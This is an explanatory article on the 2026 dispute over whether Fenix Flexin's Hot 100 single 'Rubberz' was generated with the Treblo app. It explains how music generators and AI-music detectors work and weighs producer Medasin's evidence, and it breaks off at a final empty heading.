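# Medasin's Allegation That the 2026 Summer Hit "Rubberz" Was Made With AI

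## The song, the people and the app

"Rubberz" is a 2026 single by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin that reached No. 58 on the Hot 100, Billboard's main weekly US song chart. On 30 July 2026 the producer Medasin posted a video arguing that Fenix Flexin had made it with Treblo, a little-known AI app that turns written requests into finished recordings. Within days Treblo's makers released a detector that flagged the song. The rapper had denied using AI but later appeared to concede some use of it, which The Fader's *Tyga and Fenix Flexin are not beating the AI allegations* (2026) dates to 7 August. The Verge's *Fenix Flexin isn't even denying using AI to make 'Rubberz' anymore* quotes his words on Instagram, "never said I didn't use AI", and his insistence that AI had nothing to do with the recording process.

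### The people and the label

Fenix Flexin, born Fenixomar Rypinski in 1995, is a founding member of Shoreline Mafia, a rap group that formed in Los Angeles in 2016 and gained a local following with its first mixtape in 2017. Its debut album reached No. 27 on Billboard's album chart in 2020. In April of that year he announced he was leaving. He released several mixtapes and an album under his own name, then rejoined in 2024. The group first appeared on the Hot 100 with its reunion single, "Heat Stick", which reached No. 97. "Rubberz" reached No. 58 on the same chart.

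The credited producer of "Rubberz" is Purps on the Beat. In hip-hop, the producer usually builds the instrumental track, and the rapper writes and records a vocal over it. A text-to-music generator produces both at once. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot ...* (2026) reported Medasin's allegation that the song was "fully" AI-generated. He was therefore questioning the work of both Purps on the Beat and the rapper, Fenix Flexin.

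Medasin is an independent musician. In *Is This Song of the Summer Actually Made With AI?*, published in the magazine Vice, Catlin (2026) called him an "artist/producer". For his allegation, he drew on a working producer's knowledge of studio software and his own trials of the app.

Empire, the independent label that released the song, is based in San Francisco, Treblo's home city. Gazetteer SF, a local news site, asked the label about the allegation for its article *How San Francisco gave 'Rubberz' its bounce* and had received no answer when it published. In a January interview with the investment firm Sixth Street, months before the song came out, Empire's chief executive, Ghazi Shami, said that anyone in the music business who did not use AI in some form would be at a "severe competitive disadvantage". His remark was about the industry and is not evidence that the label knew how its artist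 had made this record.

### The song

Empire released "Rubberz" on 5 June 2026. XXL's *Fenix Flexin's Viral Song 'Rubberz' Has People Convinced It's AI* said the beat sounded as if it came straight out of *Miami Vice*, the 1980s police series. A week after the release, Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026) described a "fussy and synthy dance-pop track" on which the rapper Fenix Flexin sings in a British accent, close to an impression of Morrissey, the singer of the English band the Smiths.

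None of this sounds like his earlier records. *How Do You Define An 'AI Song?'* (andrejgee, 2026) describes Shoreline Mafia's usual songs as gritty and flashy, over "ominous synths and bouncy percussion". On those songs Fenix Flexin raps in a slightly nasal voice, with the accent of East Hollywood, where he grew up. The voice on "Rubberz" is brighter and crisper. The lyrics have changed less. They describe heartbreak and sleepless nights but still mention a heavy diamond chain. Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* describes the same mixture, with the "lyrical hallmarks of a rap song" over something like the Smiths crossed with an arcade game.

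In January he told XXL that he meant to "completely revamp" his sound over about two years and would use his solo projects to prepare listeners for the change. His publicist later presented the single as a tribute to the 1980s pop and new wave he had loved when he was young. The turn to synth-pop can therefore be explained without AI, and the genre alone is weak evidence that AI was used. The voice is harder to explain, and one commenter XXL quoted in June wanted a live performance as proof that it was his.

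The song found an audience quickly. In *Fenix Flexin Announces Headlining Tour, Launching in August* (2026), a press release dated 1 July, the publicist Audible Treats reported more than 45 million streams across all platforms. It also reported 1.2 million streams a day, a Hot 100 peak to date of No. 63, No. 23 on Apple Music's all-genre chart, and No. 1 on the Global Shazam 200, which ranks the songs people most often try to identify with the Shazam app. These are promotional figures, and the two streaming figures don't quite match. Forty-five million streams in the 26 days since release would average about 1.7 million a day, so the lower daily rate presumably describes a slower stretch or a narrower count.

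Stereogum reported that the song had reached No. 58 on the Hot 100 by 4 August. Its music video had about 7 million views at the time. Defector, writing after the rapper had changed his account, still gave No. 58 as the peak. Both publications call "Rubberz" the first AI record to make the Hot 100. That is true only if Medasin is mostly right and no earlier AI record reached the chart unnoticed.

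### How a text-to-music generator works

A user of such a program starts with a plain request ("a sad song about a rainy city"), a set of style tags, full lyrics, or some combination. NeuronFeed's *What Sonauto does*, a software directory's entry on Treblo, lists thousands of tags for genre, mood, era, instruments and type of voice. If the user doesn't supply lyrics, the program can write them.

If users leave the lyrics to the program, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) typically writes them before any audio is generated. It adds a piece of text at a time, choosing among the continuations that its training has made likely. Similar requests therefore tend to produce similar images and rhymes, even for users who have never heard each other's songs.

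A different model makes the music, and the first difficulty is the amount of data. A CD-quality recording holds 44,100 measurements of the sound wave per second in each of two channels, or more than 20 million numbers for a four-minute song. Engineers therefore first train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a recording into a much shorter sequence of number lists, called latents, and the decoder turns latents back into sound. Training adjusts the two together until the rebuilt recording is close to the original. In *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024), the compressed sequence has 21.5 steps per second, or roughly one for every 2,000 measurements in a channel. The longest song the paper's model produces is 4 minutes 45 seconds, which takes about 6,100 steps.

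The generator produces a new sequence of this kind to fit the user's request. Two designs are common in 2026, and some systems combine them. An autoregressive model represents music as discrete tokens and predicts them in order, much as a language model does with text. A latent diffusion model starts from random noise and refines a whole stretch of latents together.

Diffusion training, in one common version, takes the latents *z* of a real recording along with a description *c* of it, and blends in random noise *ε*:

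*z_t* = (1 − *t*) *z* + *t ε*

Here *t* sets the amount of noise, from 0 (the clean recording) to 1 (only noise). The network receives *z_t*, *t* and *c*, and predicts *ε* − *z*, the direction from music to noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction over a very large number of examples. To make a new song, the program starts at *t* = 1 with fresh noise, supplies the user's request as *c*, and moves in small steps against the predicted direction until it reaches *t* = 0. The resulting latents resemble those of recordings that fit the request. The decoder converts them into a sound wave, which the user downloads as an ordinary audio file. To sing particular words, a model also needs the lyrics as input, and it must have learned from recordings of singing how written words correspond to sung sounds.

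Two features of this process matter for the dispute over "Rubberz". In the basic design, the system generates the voice, drums and synthesizers together as one finished mix, so there is no studio session and there are no separate tracks. The starting noise is also random, so the same request yields a different song each time. Anyone who tries to reproduce a suspect recording from its likely prompt can expect to get similar songs, but hardly ever the same recording.

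A musician can also load the downloaded file into ordinary music software, cut it up, replace the drums and sing over it. People in the business call a recording AI-generated if a model made all or most of it, and AI-assisted if a model played a smaller part in human work. But the rulebooks draw the line in different places, and a listener who has only the finished song may be unable to tell which term applies.

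### Treblo

Treblo started as Sonauto, which the start-up investor Y Combinator backed in early 2024. The company's Y Combinator profile, *Sonauto*, lists 2023 as the founding year and Hayden Housen and Ryan Tremblay as the founders. According to the job site Zero G Talent, Tremblay studied computer science and history at Cornell, and Housen had interned at two technology companies, working on the machine-learning team at one. Y Combinator (2026) still listed four employees in November 2026.

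The first version, which ran on an in-house model called Melodia, apparently came out around March 2024, since Tremblay said in January 2025 that ten months had passed. In their announcement, reproduced on hunted.space, the founders promised that a user could describe the music and the words and "receive a fully-produced song in seconds". The samples they posted on Product Hunt, a site where software makers present new products, included an "AI Katy Perry song" and an Elvis song about a change of business plan.

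Tremblay's remark comes from his launch note for the second version, preserved in hunted.space's *Sonauto v2 Beta*. He wrote that he and Housen had done all the research and training themselves over a few months, and that the service was "completely free and unlimited". He also wrote that users of the largest competitor kept complaining that its model turned every prompt into generic modern pop, so he and Housen had aimed for variety across "thousands of genres, decades, and styles". One would hope that a model built for such variety could produce a passable imitation of music from 1985. But the better-known generators, Suno and Udio, can also produce 1980s pastiche, so the style of "Rubberz" does not point to Treblo in particular.

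The app is still free, and the G2 directory entry *Sonauto AI* lists iPhone and Android versions. Extruct AI lists the current model as "v3 Preview" and its maximum song length as four and a half minutes.

Catlin reported that Sonauto changed its name to Treblo two days before "Rubberz" came out, which puts the change on 3 June 2026. Some directories still use Sonauto for the company and Treblo for the app. The date matters because one of Medasin's clues was a file name with "Sonauto" in it.

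Much less is public about the model. Wombatech's *Sonauto*, a promotional article and so a weak source, relays a post on the forum Hacker News in which the founders said they had built a latent diffusion model, choosing it over a language-model design because it gave users more control. If that is right, the account of diffusion above fits at least the early versions, but the app may have been running a different model by the spring of 2026, when snippets of "Rubberz" began to circulate. Tremblay's 2025 launch note gives neither the model's size nor the recordings he and Housen trained it on, and the August coverage in Stereogum and Gazetteer SF added nothing on either point. The Katy Perry and Elvis samples raise an obvious question about the training data but do not show what it contained.

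Tremblay said in August that the company had never spoken to Fenix Flexin and had learned of the song only after it reached the Hot 100. By November the company's Y Combinator listing advertised that some users "have even made Hot 100 hits", without naming any.

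## June and July 2026: suspicion, denials and detectors that found nothing

Listeners suspected that "Rubberz" was made with AI before the full song was released. Fenix Flexin had posted snippets online, and on 2 June 2026, three days before Empire released the song, an interviewer asked him whether it was AI. Over the next two months, people gave many reasons for suspecting AI, but most were weaker than they seemed.

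### What listeners heard

Much of the talk was about the accent. Defector later wrote that AI's part in the song had been obvious from the start, unless one believed that a rapper raised in Los Angeles sang like an Englishman. But singers often put on accents. British rock singers have borrowed American ones since the 1960s, and a tribute to English new wave gives an American singer a reason to do the reverse. Timbre is somewhat better evidence, because it is harder to change than an accent. The Daily Wire's *Rapper Insists He Freestyled Hit Song Critics Claim Its AI Slop* described a distinctive voice that was "totally changed" on the record. Studio effects can also alter timbre a good deal, though, and the commenters were comparing by ear.

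Others pointed to flaws in the audio. Daily News' *Rapper Fenix Flexin's Hit Single 'Rubberz' Suspected of Being AI-Generated*, an aggregator's summary that credits unnamed analysts, lists digital distortion in the drum reverb, reverb that stops abruptly, and awkward vocal rhythms. It suggests that developers often train music models on compressed recordings and the models reproduce the damage. That may be so, but social media apps also compress the clips people post, so a snippet can sound damaged however it was made. The abrupt reverb is even weaker evidence, because producers in the 1980s cut off drum reverb on purpose (called gated reverb), and anyone imitating the period would probably copy it.

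According to the same summary, the lyrics are plain couplets with no logical progression. The song rhymes "rain" with "chain", as do plenty of songs written by people. Language models learn such rhymes from human lyrics, so the rhymes don't show whether a model or an ordinary songwriter wrote the song. The cover art is "almost certainly AI, too", according to a caption in The Verge's *Is this Billboard Hot 100 hit AI slop?*. An artist who uses an image generator may be more willing to use a music generator, but the picture and the recording come from different programs and often from different people.

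On Monday 8 June, the web performance series On The Radar posted a video of Fenix Flexin performing the song. Stereogum described it as "apparently lip-synced". Someone who could not sing the part might well mime it, but performers also mime to recordings of their own voices, usually because the result sounds better. One commenter quoted by XXL had already decided that the rapper had used AI, and wrote out the prompt he imagined the rapper had typed: "Make Me A Miami Vice /Scarface 70's Song Using My Voice".

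A useful way to weigh any of these clues is to ask how much likelier it would be if a generator had made the song than if people had. In symbols, for a clue *E*:

odds of AI after seeing *E* = odds of AI before × P(*E* | AI) / P(*E* | human)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the clue barely matters, however odd it seems. Couplets and cut-off reverb probably have ratios not far above 1, while the changed voice has a higher one. Multiplying all the ratios together would exaggerate the case because the clues are not independent. A deliberate imitation of 1980s English pop would alone account for the accent, the synthesizers and the reverb.

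People are also generally poor at recognizing AI-made music. DW, the German broadcaster, reported a study by the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos in which 97% of respondents could not tell fully AI-made tracks from human ones. Guessing would get a single track right half the time, so the test presumably required several correct answers from each person. UChicago News' *Is that song AI-generated?* reported that even professional musicians beat chance only slightly in research at the University of Chicago.

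Euronews' *'Rubberz'* (2026) drew the opposite lesson on 4 August. Based on this song, its summary gives "a definitive yes" to the question of whether fans and artists can tell when music is AI-generated. One case can't support that, because a fair count would have to include the AI songs that nobody questioned and the human songs that people wrongly called AI. People made such accusations readily that summer. Another commenter in XXL's report complained that listeners were calling everything AI, including a new song by the Louisville rapper EST Gee. The crowd may have been right to suspect "Rubberz", but its method had a high error rate.

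### The denials

The rapper's first recorded answer came on 2 June, in an interview with Shaka Wear. He said he could understand why people thought the song was made with AI, since the music was "so far left". He traced his taste to his childhood and his father's records, saying "that's what Pops is listening to". Stereogum observed that he explained why he liked the style without confirming or denying the use of AI.

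In a podcast episode that Stereogum dates to Tuesday 9 June, host Bootleg Kev played the song for the Los Angeles singer Blxst and said Fenix Flexin had told him it was not AI-generated. The rapper denied it himself the same day, in the comments under On The Radar's Instagram post. Complex's *Fenix Flexin Shuts Down Claims That "Rubberz" Was Made Using AI* indicates that he was replying to a comment about the podcast. "No sirrrrrrr, recorded same as all music I do!" he wrote. He added that the only differences were "auto tune reverb and me using my fake uk accent".

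This is the clearest denial of the summer. In context, "No sirrrrrrr" is his answer to the charge that the song was AI. The explanation that follows covers only how he recorded the song, not who or what composed it or made the instrumental. He relied on much the same distinction in August, but a reader in June had no reason to notice it.

His account of the voice is possible. Auto-Tune, a pitch-correction program, moves sung notes to the nearest correct pitch and at strong settings makes a voice sound smooth and artificial. Reverb adds the echo of a room. Neither would turn a Los Angeles accent into an English one, but he said he had put on the accent himself. A screenshot circulated of another comment in which he supposedly wrote that he was always "talking like im from uk half the day". Stereogum could not tell whether it was genuine, so it should not count for or against him.

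Later in June, Fenix Flexin sang parts of the song without accompaniment in a video from the interview channel Channel 5, which illseed (2026) described on 20 June in *Is Fenix Flexin Using AI For "Rubberz" Hit?* Illseed, a columnist at AllHipHop, did not think he sounded "that good" but found his case for the accent compelling, and also wondered whether the whole argument had become marketing. The video is better evidence than the On The Radar clip because it has no backing track. It indicates that he could do the accent, but it can't establish that his voice is on the record, since a person can learn to imitate a song after a program has generated it. A weak unaccompanied performance doesn't show that the voice isn't his either, because pitch correction can repair such singing.

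He also insisted that he had freestyled the song, according to the headline of a Daily Wire report from around the start of August. In rap, to freestyle is to make up words at the microphone, or at least without writing them down first. The claim fits the loose progression of the lyrics and would explain the lack of a written draft. It would also mean that someone had recorded him finding the words, and those rough takes would have been far more persuasive than another interview. The claim does not cover the instrumental, which was the work of the credited producer, Purps on the Beat.

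Purps's position is harder to establish. Stereogum reported on 12 June that he had not commented. On 4 August it wrote that he and Fenix Flexin had both "vehemently denied" the theory, but it linked that statement to its own 12 June article. Purps may have denied the theory between those dates, but that article doesn't show that he did, so it is safer to attribute the June denials to Fenix Flexin alone.

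Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer Was Made With*, wrote that the rapper changed his account "after months of denying it to fans". That summary is fair, although the denials varied. The rapper was evasive on 2 June, flatly denied it on 9 June and gave a theatrical denial on Channel 5.

### What the detectors reported

The results that AI-music detectors gave for "Rubberz" before August are poorly documented. These classifiers estimate from the audio whether a generator made a recording, so they ought to be better evidence than comments and interviews. *Fenix Flexin新歌《Rubberz》陷AI生成质疑* (2026), a Chinese news brief published by DoNews on 2 August, gives the most specific figures. It reports that several tools rated the lyrics and the cover art as AI-made with more than 97% confidence, while tools that examined the audio gave only 20% to 30%. A notice under the brief states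 that an AI model wrote it. The brief does not name the tools or the people who ran them, so its figures are more a lead than a finding. The Daily News summary also reports that detectors flagged the lyrics and artwork with high confidence, but it doesn't name them either, and both items may draw on the same report.

If the figures are roughly right, there are two possible explanations, and it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which is correct. People may have used AI programs for the words and the picture but sung and played the song themselves. Or a music generator may have produced the recording, and the audio detectors missed it.

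Text detectors commonly look for predictable wording, and pop lyrics are short, repetitive and predictable by design, so the 97% score should not be read as a 97% chance that a machine wrote the lyrics. The 20% to 30% score for the audio is also not a probability in the everyday sense, because a detector's output depends on the recordings its developers trained it on and the mix of songs they expected it to check. A score in that range would usually count as "human", though not emphatically.

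Deezer's detector would have been the most informative one to run. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deezer is the only streaming service that publicly labels AI music with its own detector. Of the four detectors tested in the paper, only variants of a Deezer classifier were accurate. The June reports in Stereogum, XXL and Complex mention no result from Deezer's detector for "Rubberz". The Chicago researchers used Deezer's labels to classify 40.7 million tracks on Spotify, but their data end in May 2026, just before the song came out.

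The song's presence on streaming services does not show that it was made without AI. Wu and colleagues generated songs with AI and submitted them to 11 independent distributors, the companies that deliver recordings to Spotify and similar services. Five of the 11 had stated that they would not distribute AI-generated music, but nearly all 11 accepted the songs. The two that refused did so for reasons unrelated to AI.

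### How an audio detector works

Most published detectors first turn a recording into a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness showing how much sound there is at each point. Developers cut spectrograms of known human and known AI songs into short pieces and train a neural network on them, usually a convolutional network like those used to sort photographs. Training adjusts the network so that it labels as many pieces as possible correctly. For a new song, the program scores each piece and combines the scores.

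Nobody tells the network which features to use. It may learn something about composition, but it can reach the right labels more easily by finding faint marks that a generator's decoder leaves in the sound. The decoder turns a few numbers, called latents, into the many that make up a sound wave, using several layers that each multiply the number of steps.

A common type of layer multiplies the steps by a factor *s* by placing *s* − 1 zeros after each value and then applying a learned filter to fill the gaps. Suppose the values going in are all the same. After the zeros go in, the signal is a regular train of pulses, one every *s* steps. The spectrum of such a train is a set of evenly spaced lines at the frequencies

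*f_k* = *k R* / *s*,  for *k* = 1, 2, 3, …

where *R* is the number of steps per second coming out of the layer. With *R* = 44,100 and *s* = 4, the lines fall at 11,025 Hz and 22,050 Hz. Real signals vary, but they usually contain some constant part, and the filter does not remove the whole pattern. Earlier layers add lines at closer intervals. The result is a faint comb of fixed frequencies, generally too quiet for anyone to notice.

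In *Generalising AI-Music Detection*, Bordovský credits Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer with proving that such layers must leave these peaks. The peaks depend on the decoder's architecture, not its training data, so retraining a model on different music doesn't move them. But a generator with a different decoder produces peaks at different frequencies, and a detector trained on the first decoder's peaks may miss them.

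### Why an unfamiliar generator can pass

Bordovský, an independent researcher and composer, tried to avoid this problem with measurements that would detect a comb at any spacing. He tested them on 64 tracks from seven generators and 60 real tracks. He compared methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI track scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. His first measure looked for any regularly spaced peaks and had an AUC of 0.37, worse than guessing. The overtones of a musical note are also evenly spaced, and the real music had many of them.

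His second measure relied on the fact that notes change pitch while a decoder's comb stays at fixed frequencies. It looked for narrow lines between 10,000 and 18,000 Hz that persisted through nearly the whole track. It reached 0.68 overall, but results varied widely between generators. Real music scored 1.56 on this measure, against 4.20 for AudioLDM and 3.36 for MusicGen, two research models. The commercial generators Suno and Udio scored 1.61 and 0.80, so Udio's tracks looked less artificial than real music. These numbers are rough, with only eight to ten tracks per generator, but they suggest that a generic test for decoder traces works worst on the most polished systems, which are the ones a musician would be likely to choose.

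A trained network can pick up subtler marks, provided that it has been trained on music from the same generator. For *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect*, a follow-up posted on 25 June 2026, Bordovský trained one on about 13,500 tracks from twelve generators and a large collection of real music. It was about 96% accurate on new tracks from those generators. But it rated music from Lyria, a Google model absent from the training set, "100% human". It also failed on version 4 of Suno, although he had trained it on earlier versions and a later one.

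Treblo was probably a larger gap for many detectors. A June 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues listed the leading commercial generators as Suno, Udio, Boomy, AIVA and Soundraw. The list includes neither Treblo nor its earlier name, Sonauto. Detector companies disclose little about their training data, so outsiders can't check whether a given product was trained on Treblo songs. Rasha Rahman, who founded the detection company HumanStandard, said in Music AI's *As AI Music Fills Catalogs, New Tools Emerge To Preserve Listener Trust* that detection is also difficult because anyone can collect songs and train a model privately. He called the contest between generators and detectors "a cat and mouse situation".

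If a detector correctly passes 99% of human songs and misses 4% of songs from the generators it knows, a "human" verdict multiplies the odds that one of those generators made the song by 0.04 / 0.99, or about one twenty-fifth. If the same detector misses 95% of songs from an unfamiliar generator, the factor is 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96, so the verdict hardly changes the odds. The 95% is an illustration, not a measured rate for Treblo. If Treblo's actual rate were close to that, a low score in July would have been decent evidence that "Rubberz" wasn't made with Suno, but almost no evidence that it wasn't made with Treblo.

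Some companies say they have dealt with this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Modulate, a firm known for moderating voice chat in online games, had trained a music detector to recognise AI patterns broadly instead of relying on the quirks of any one tool. That is the right aim, but Bordovský's results give some reason to test the detector on generators left out of its training data before accepting the claim. A company can more easily detect songs from its own generator because it can produce as many examples as it likes. Treblo released a detector for its own songs on 3 August.

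Detectors can also mistake real recordings for AI. In his follow-up, Bordovský passed a real recording through Encodec, a neural codec that compresses audio with an encoder and decoder much like those inside a generator. His trained network gave the track an AI score of 97.7%, and a separate detector that he had trained only to recognise Encodec's traces gave it 99.8%. The second detector flagged almost no tracks from Suno, Udio or MusicGen. This was a single experiment, but it supports his view that the network was largely detecting decoders and not authorship. A positive result for "Rubberz" would therefore also have needed care, because a detector might have flagged a real vocal that had been run through software with a neural decoder.

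That risk has shaped some products. Music Business Worldwide's *Tech startup RTM Audio launches AI music detector UAI* describes a system that labels a track as AI-made only when two independent detectors flag it. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of human songs and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag about one human song in 10,000. Bordovský's two detectors were not independent, since both got the same processed recording wrong. Requiring two flags protects human musicians but lets more AI songs through, because a song goes unlabeled if either detector misses it.

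Test conditions also matter, even when the generator is familiar. In *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring*, López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues (2026) took human-made production music of the kind television companies license and had Suno 3.5 continue each piece to get AI music in a closely matching style. They built 1,647 pairs of one-minute excerpts, 54.9 hours in all, and mixed in speech at levels typical of television. They graded detectors by F1 score, which falls both when a detector misses AI music and when it flags human music. A simple convolutional network scored 99.97% on clean five-second clips but 27.6% on the simulated broadcasts, where the best of three more elaborate models scored 61.1%.

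The simple network had trained on Suno 3.5, the version that made the test music, so an unfamiliar generator can't explain its collapse. Speech was a large part of the problem, and every model lost about ten percentage points even when the speech was almost inaudible. Very short clips were also a problem, and two of the elaborate models fell to 72% when they had only two seconds of music. These findings apply to the snippets and interview clips people were arguing over in early June, which often had someone talking over the music. They don't apply directly to the finished "Rubberz", which anyone could test as a clean, full-length file.

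## 30 July: what Medasin's video showed

On Thursday 30 July Medasin posted a video on Instagram in which, WIRED reported, he ruled out Suno and Udio and said he believed "Rubberz" was made with Treblo. According to the magazine, none of the well-known detectors had flagged the song. This result fits a human recording as well as it fits a song made with such an obscure app.

Medasin's evidence was a file name in one of the rapper's old posts and a song that Treblo produced when he asked for something like "Rubberz".

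### The file name

Medasin showed a screen capture of an old Instagram Story in which, according to WIRED, Fenix Flexin teased his new 1980s sound. Medasin froze the picture and enlarged it until viewers could read a file name ending in "Sonauto.mp3". Treblo was called Sonauto until two days before the song came out.

The renaming explains what "Sonauto" meant and allows a rough check on the date, though by itself it is not evidence about the song. Stereogum reported in June that the rapper had posted snippets before the release. The app still had its old name when he posted them, so a file he downloaded from it in those weeks could well have carried that name. The name "Treblo.mp3" in a Story from May would instead have suggested a forgery.

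Accounts of the video differ on what the file was. Catlin wrote that the rapper had kept "Sonauto" in "the song's file name". Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Responds To Viral Breakdown Claiming "Rubberz" Is "Fully" AI-Generated* (2026) describes it as the name of a song snippet he posted, and Stereogum later called it one of the snippets of "Rubberz". WIRED's description is narrower and safer to rely on, since it mentions only a Story about the new sound. If the file contained "Rubberz", some version of the song had come out of the app or at least passed through it, but the link to the single is less direct if the file was another experiment in the same style.

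Even on that version the clue is a good one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one musician in 20 who built a song on Treblo's output would let the file name slip into a post. Suppose also that one in 2,000 who had not used the app for the song would happen to show such a file. The likelihood ratio is then

0.05 / 0.0005 = 100

and someone who had put the odds of Treblo at 1 to 10 should now put them at 10 to 1. Both rates are guesses. But the second is surely small, because the app was obscure and a musician who never touched it would have little reason to have one of its files.

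There are innocent explanations. A friend could have sent him the file, or he could have tried the app for ideas, as many musicians do with new software, and then recorded something of his own with Purps on the Beat. Stereogum reported on 31 July that Purps had argued that artists should use AI like any other tool and had called Auto-Tune basically AI, but had not admitted that a model generated this song.

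A musician who used Treblo for a rough demo and one who released its output unchanged could both end up with a file of that name. The name is about equally likely in either case, so it gives almost no support to the word "fully" in Medasin's allegation.

All of this assumes the screen capture is authentic. Anyone with an image editor can change a file name, so the best confirmation would be a second copy of the Story, saved by someone else before the dispute. WIRED, Stereogum and Catlin describe the frame as Medasin presented it, and none of them reports signs of tampering. WIRED's account of the rapper's reply that afternoon mentions a project file but no objection to the screenshot. This is weak evidence that the screenshot is real, since the rapper could easily have complained about a fake.

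### The demonstration

Medasin then tried to recreate "Rubberz" with Treblo. He chose tags such as "80s synthwave" (synthwave is recent electronic music modelled on the films and pop of the 1980s) and asked the program to write lyrics about a "rapper lifestyle". WIRED found that the result sounded very similar to "Rubberz" and that the lyrics shared several images. Catlin and Stereogum both reported that he also made bad Eminem songs with the app. Those songs show that the app can imitate a rapper on request, but they have no particular bearing on "Rubberz".

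The table compares the lyrics that WIRED singled out. The last pair comes from the magazine's own trial of the app.

| Shared image | "Rubberz" | Treblo's output |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy chain | "now I bought a heavy diamond chain" | "Diamond chains hanging heavy" (Medasin) |
| A face in a glass or a drink | "Still seeing your face in the glass" | "I see your face in the champagne bubbles" (Medasin) |
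| Thick pockets | "My pocket's getting thicker" | a variant of "pockets thick" (Medasin) |
| False smiles | "plastic smiles" | "plastic smiles" (Medasin) |
| Rings and a scent | "Gold rings on my fingers / Still your perfume lingers" | "Rings on every finger / Leather seats and cedar scent linger" (WIRED) |

Medasin's video presented the released lyrics accurately. HotNewHipHop (2026) printed the lines about the chain and the pocket in its article on the single, and andrejgee quoted the chain line on 24 June, five weeks before the video.

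Some of the matches are stronger than others. Heavy diamond chains and full pockets are among the most common boasts in rap, so almost any writer asked to describe a rapper's lifestyle might use them. The line about a face is a looser match than it seems, because the "glass" in "Rubberz" could be a drink, a window or a mirror. "Plastic smiles" is probably the strongest of Medasin's four matches, because it is the closest in wording and a writer asked for chains and money would have no particular reason to use it. But it is an old phrase for insincerity, and a songwriter could easily have thought of it.

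Medasin had heard "Rubberz" and wrote a request that described it, which also made matches likely. A sad 1980s love song with a rapper's boasts needs some jewelry, some money and a person who has gone, and is likely to include a night scene and a drink. A human songwriter with the same instructions would probably have produced some of the same images.

A fair comparison must also count the lyrics that don't match. The four lines that HotNewHipHop printed also mention swiped cards, stacked chips, sinking ships, a watch that moves quicker and money that talks louder. WIRED gives no Treblo counterpart for any of these. Some may have appeared in songs that Medasin or the magazine generated but did not quote. Without the full lyrics of every attempt, readers see only the generated lines that matched.

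The voice could have been stronger evidence than the words. Stereogum wrote that Medasin showed how easily he could replicate the vocal style of "Rubberz" with Treblo, and called his case very convincing. But singers can easily share a style, as the many who sound like Morrissey demonstrate. Speaker verification is more exact. It uses a neural network to turn each recording into a list of numbers, with similar lists for recordings of the same person. An investigator could use it to compare the voice on "Rubberz" with the voices on a hundred Treblo songs and on Fenix Flexin's earlier records. The accent and pitch correction would make the results less reliable, so the investigator would also need a recording of Fenix Flexin singing the song with the same accent and effects. None of the reports on the video mentions such a test.

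### WIRED's repeat of the test

WIRED's reporter tested whether Treblo would produce such a song for other users. The reporter entered tags like "80s synthwave", asked for rap lyrics, and got the couplet about rings and cedar scent on the first attempt. Further attempts with small changes gave similar results whenever the reporter combined an "80s" tag with a request for rap lyrics. The program kept rhyming "finger" with "linger" and mentioning rings, glass and pockets. Its songs also tended to move from night into day. The reporter compared these patterns to ChatGPT's frequent use of em dashes.

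A close match on a stranger's first attempt makes it much less likely that Medasin generated hundreds of songs and showed the one that happened to resemble "Rubberz", which viewers could not have ruled out from the video alone. It suggests that the app regularly produces this overlap in response to this kind of request.

The rhyme is weaker evidence than it looks. "Linger" is the only common English word that rhymes fully with "finger", so human songwriters who end a line on "finger" tend to use it too. Both couplets also mention rings on fingers and a scent that lingers, but a writer who needs the rhyme in a song about wealth and a lost lover would easily think of rings and perfume.

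WIRED's trial was a limited test. The reporter already knew Medasin's results and what to look for, and the article doesn't say how many songs the reporter generated or how many lacked the familiar phrases. More importantly, the reporter tried only Treblo. The trial is good evidence that Treblo's lyrics often resemble "Rubberz", but it doesn't show how often other lyrics do. Gazetteer SF noted the following week that music writers and YouTubers were making their own cases about the song, but more trials with Treblo wouldn't show how common the resemblance is in other lyrics.

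Treblo's founders trained their own music model, but WIRED and Stereogum don't report where the app's lyrics come from. If Treblo uses another developer's general-purpose language model, the habits that WIRED noticed may come from that model. Rival music apps and ordinary chatbots could then produce the same phrases, so the lyrics would suggest that AI was used but not that Treblo was.

### A proper control

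A control would have been easy to run, because it needs only lyrics. Someone who had not seen Treblo's output would first list the distinctive phrases and images in "Rubberz", including those with no known counterpart. A second person would then give the same tags and request to Treblo, Suno, Udio and a general chatbot, and collect 100 sets of lyrics from each.

The human-written songs for comparison need to be chosen more carefully. The best would be songs in which rappers sing over synth-pop about money and heartbreak. They should date from before 2022, so that a language model is unlikely to have written them. Rap songs in general would be a poor choice because most are not 1980s-style love songs, and so would 1980s hits, because few mention diamond chains. If there are too few suitable songs, an investigator could pay songwriters to fulfil Medasin's request without hearing "Rubberz".

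Judges who do not know where each set came from would then count the listed phrases, using matching rules set in advance (for example, whether "champagne bubbles" matches "glass"). If the phrases are common in Treblo's lyrics and rare in all the others, they suggest that the lyrics came from Treblo. If they are common in every generator's lyrics and rare in people's, a language model probably wrote the words of "Rubberz", but it could have been any of several. If they are common in the human songs too, the lyric comparison is very weak evidence.

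A hundred songs would be enough to find large differences but not to show that a phrase is extremely rare. If "plastic smiles" appeared in none of 100 human songs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate of one in several thousand, an investigator would have to search a large database of lyrics, which is practical for exact phrases but harder for images that can be worded in many ways.

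"Rubberz" existed by the start of June, and both men ran their tests after its lyrics were public. A language model that had been updated since then, or that could search the web, might have picked up phrases from the song. Nothing in the reports suggests that this happened, and the similar phrases across WIRED's attempts look more like a pattern the model already had than copying from one song. If songs that Treblo users saved before June contain the same phrases, that would show the model didn't get them from "Rubberz".

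### "A mathematical impossibility"

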